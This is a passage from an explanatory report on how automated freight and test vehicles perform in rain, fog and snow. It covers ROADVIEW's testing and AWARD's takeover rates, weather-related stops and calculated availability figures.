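VTT tested the weather-aware navigation and speed control on public roads near Tampere, in southern Finland, and at the Lapland Proving Ground, a closed track where engineers can brake hard on ice without endangering other drivers. Public roads add traffic and road surfaces not prepared for the test.

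A separate sensor measured friction just in front of the right front tyre, so the prediction could be checked along that wheel's path but not on the left side of the vehicle. This limitation matters when one wheel track is cleared and the other is icy, because uneven grip can turn a vehicle as it brakes.

The project also used the engineering company AVL's weather hall in Roding, Germany. According to CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow*, the hall can produce up to 120 mm of rain an hour and fog that cuts visibility to about 7 m. An hour of rain at that maximum rate is more than San Antonio's airport recorded on the whole day of the Waymo flood. By the stopping-distance formula, a vehicle with 7 m of visibility on a wet road can travel at only about 4.5 m/s (10 mph), so the hall can create conditions in which a supervisor should probably order a stop.

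Engineers can repeat the same fog or rain in the hall after each software change, which they cannot do outdoors. The published figures from these tests mainly measure perception. CCAM reports that removing false lidar points caused by weather improved object detection by up to 2% and scene labelling by about 5%. These small gains may matter if they prevent needless braking, but the article does not report any effect on braking.

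### The missing results for the speed controller

According to the progress report, the partners successfully tested the decision-making system in simulation and in real winter conditions. The report gives no figures. As of March 2026, CORDIS's list of the project's public deliverables included reports on visibility estimation and sensor fusion and papers on grip prediction, but nothing on the speed controller or weather-aware navigation. CCAM's account of the final event, on 19 August 2026, has no results for the controller either.

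There is therefore no public evidence of how often the controller chose a speed low enough for the vehicle to stop in time, or how often the supervisor stopped the vehicle needlessly. The tests show that researchers can run the whole chain on a real vehicle, but not that the chain makes driving safer than a fixed, cautious speed limit.

Connected Automated Driving's *Testing Automated Driving in Extreme Conditions* (2026) reports that the demonstrations confirmed the approach would work beyond passenger vehicles. A heavy truck would still need its own tests, because its brakes take longer to respond and its trailer can swing out on ice.

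### How often AWARD's vehicles needed help

EasyMile, a French developer of driverless vehicles, coordinated AWARD. *Impact Assessment and User Survey Results* (Hashimy, Neubauer and colleagues, 2024) contains the project's main public results. The baggage tractor was limited to 15 km/h and the truck to less than 30 km/h. A person was ready to take over in every trial.

| Vehicle and site | Share of driving done manually | Median time between takeovers |
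|---|---|---|
| Port tractor, Vlaardingen, near Rotterdam | 29% | 7.6 minutes |
| Baggage tractor, Oslo Airport, summer | 12% | Not given |
| Baggage tractor, Oslo Airport, winter | 24% | 6.9 minutes |
| Truck between a factory and a warehouse, Gunskirchen, Austria | 17% | 11.1 minutes |
| Forklift, Seibersdorf, Austria | 11% | Not given |

The 17% figure for the truck covers only trips where the software did more than 40% of the driving. Over the whole trial, the truck was in manual mode 40% of the time.

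None of these figures separates good weather from bad. Much of the manual driving at the port happened at a busy junction, because drivers there used eye contact and hand signals to agree who should go first. The port tractor drove safely in moderate rain, but its trials lasted only a few days.

### Snow at Oslo Airport

The share of manual driving at Oslo doubled from summer to winter, but snow was not the only difference. The winter tests took place more than a year later, and some of the stops were for debugging software. Hashimy and colleagues list 110 pauses by the operator, 27 stops for obstacles, 27 losses of position and 22 lidar errors that required cleaning. Only the lidar errors, 12% of the total, were clearly linked to weather. Most losses of position happened near gates, where the surroundings change often and satellite signals may be poor.

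The tractor also stopped unnecessarily in summer, when 70 of its 306 safety stops in 36 hours of automated driving happened with no obstacle present. Counting only winter stops would therefore exaggerate the effect of snow.

Snow still caused serious problems. The tractor could continue in light snowfall, with occasional emergency stops when snow obstructed the lidar, but a person had to drive in heavy snowfall. Snowbanks changed the surroundings that the tractor matched against its map, and its sideways error grew from 6 cm to as much as 15 cm. Airport staff cleared the runways first in severe weather, so snow sometimes narrowed the tractor's lanes.

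The safety tests led to a recommendation to raise the tractor's maximum braking from 3.5 to at least 5.6 m/s², so that it could stop in time for a pedestrian coming quickly from the side. That would help on dry ground, but snow with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.2 allows only about 2 m/s², so there the tractor's low speed protects pedestrians more than stronger brakes would. From 15 km/h, braking would take 4.4 m on such snow, compared with 1.6 m at the recommended rate.

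### Braking for leaves and rain

The truck at Gunskirchen had no filter to prevent its lidar from detecting rain as an obstacle. It braked for leaves and other small debris, and rain made this worse. It braked up to 11 times as often as human drivers on the same route. The braking shifted its cargo and could have caused a rear-end collision. Operators recorded 47 stops in 7.9 hours of driving and attributed nine to weather. Another 12 happened after the truck could not determine its position, partly because vegetation had grown and no longer matched its map.

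The same truck could not detect a pallet 14.4 cm high, so making the lidar less sensitive would have been a poor fix for the needless braking. Hashimy and colleagues suggest adding camera data, which could help the software distinguish a leaf from a pallet.

The forklift's rain filter worked and there were very few false alarms, but its pallet detection rate fell to about 80% in rain, so people had to intervene more often. Its wheels spun on snow, so the team limited its acceleration. Snow-covered pallets were also harder to detect. Asking a person for help has little downside here, because a missed pallet delays the work but is much less dangerous than a missed pedestrian.

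### Fog, and availability on paper

The evaluation report doesn't give the number of stops or interventions in fog for any of the four vehicles. CORDIS lists a separate public report on the system's performance in rain, fog and snow "at a macro level", and a second version confidential to the partners.

According to AWARD's evaluation, heavy rain and heavy snowfall stopped the project's baggage tractor. The tractor's results contradict the claim by IRU, a road transport organisation that took part, that the project demonstrated autonomous driving in all types of adverse weather, including heavy rain, snowfall and fog. In the winter tests, the tractor averaged 8.3 km/h while moving, against 15.3 km/h with a person driving, and 71% of its assignments took longer than planned. CORDIS's *All-weather sensors see driverless freight vehicles roll out at airports* nevertheless says the tractor significantly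 reduced delays compared with human workers.

AWARD's most impressive weather figures are for availability, the share of hours in which a vehicle could drive itself. Hashimy and colleagues compared 2023 weather records with the vehicles' earlier operating limits and with wider limits based on the project's new sensors.

| Site | Earlier limits | Wider limits |
|---|---|---|
| Port | 68% | 98% |
| Oslo Airport | 89% | 96% |
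| Truck route | 64% | 96% |
| Forklift (Vienna weather) | 87% | 99% |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that each vehicle works whenever the weather is within its limits, although the truck braked needlessly in ordinary rain. The new sensors, which include thermal cameras and radar for positioning, may perform better than the lidar that snow blocked at Oslo, but the table does not show whether they do. The limits are based on temperature, precipitation and visibility, so they do not account for snowbanks that remain after the weather clears.

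### Who drives when the snow is too heavy

An airport cannot plan its staffing from the yearly percentage of available hours alone, because a high percentage can still mean interruptions on many days. At Oslo, difficult weather made up only 494 hours of 2023, or 5.6% of the year, but it occurred on 85 days. About three-quarters of those hours were colder than −10 °C, which may not stop a vehicle the way heavy snowfall does.

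CORDIS's *All Weather Autonomous Real logistics operations and Demonstrations* (AWARD) suggests that a couple of remote operators could oversee a dozen vehicles. The airport simulation behind AWARD's cost estimates assumed ideal weather and five minutes of help per vehicle each hour, or 60 minutes for twelve vehicles, which two operators could easily provide. At the 14 minutes per vehicle recorded in the winter tests, twelve vehicles would need 168 minutes of help each hour, or nearly three operators working without a break.

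In heavy snowfall all twelve tractors would need drivers at once, much as the robotaxis in San Francisco all needed remote assistance during the power cut. Hashimy and colleagues ask where an airport would find so many drivers, but they don't fully answer the question. The airport could keep trained staff in other jobs and call on them when heavy snow is forecast, but that would reduce the savings from automation.
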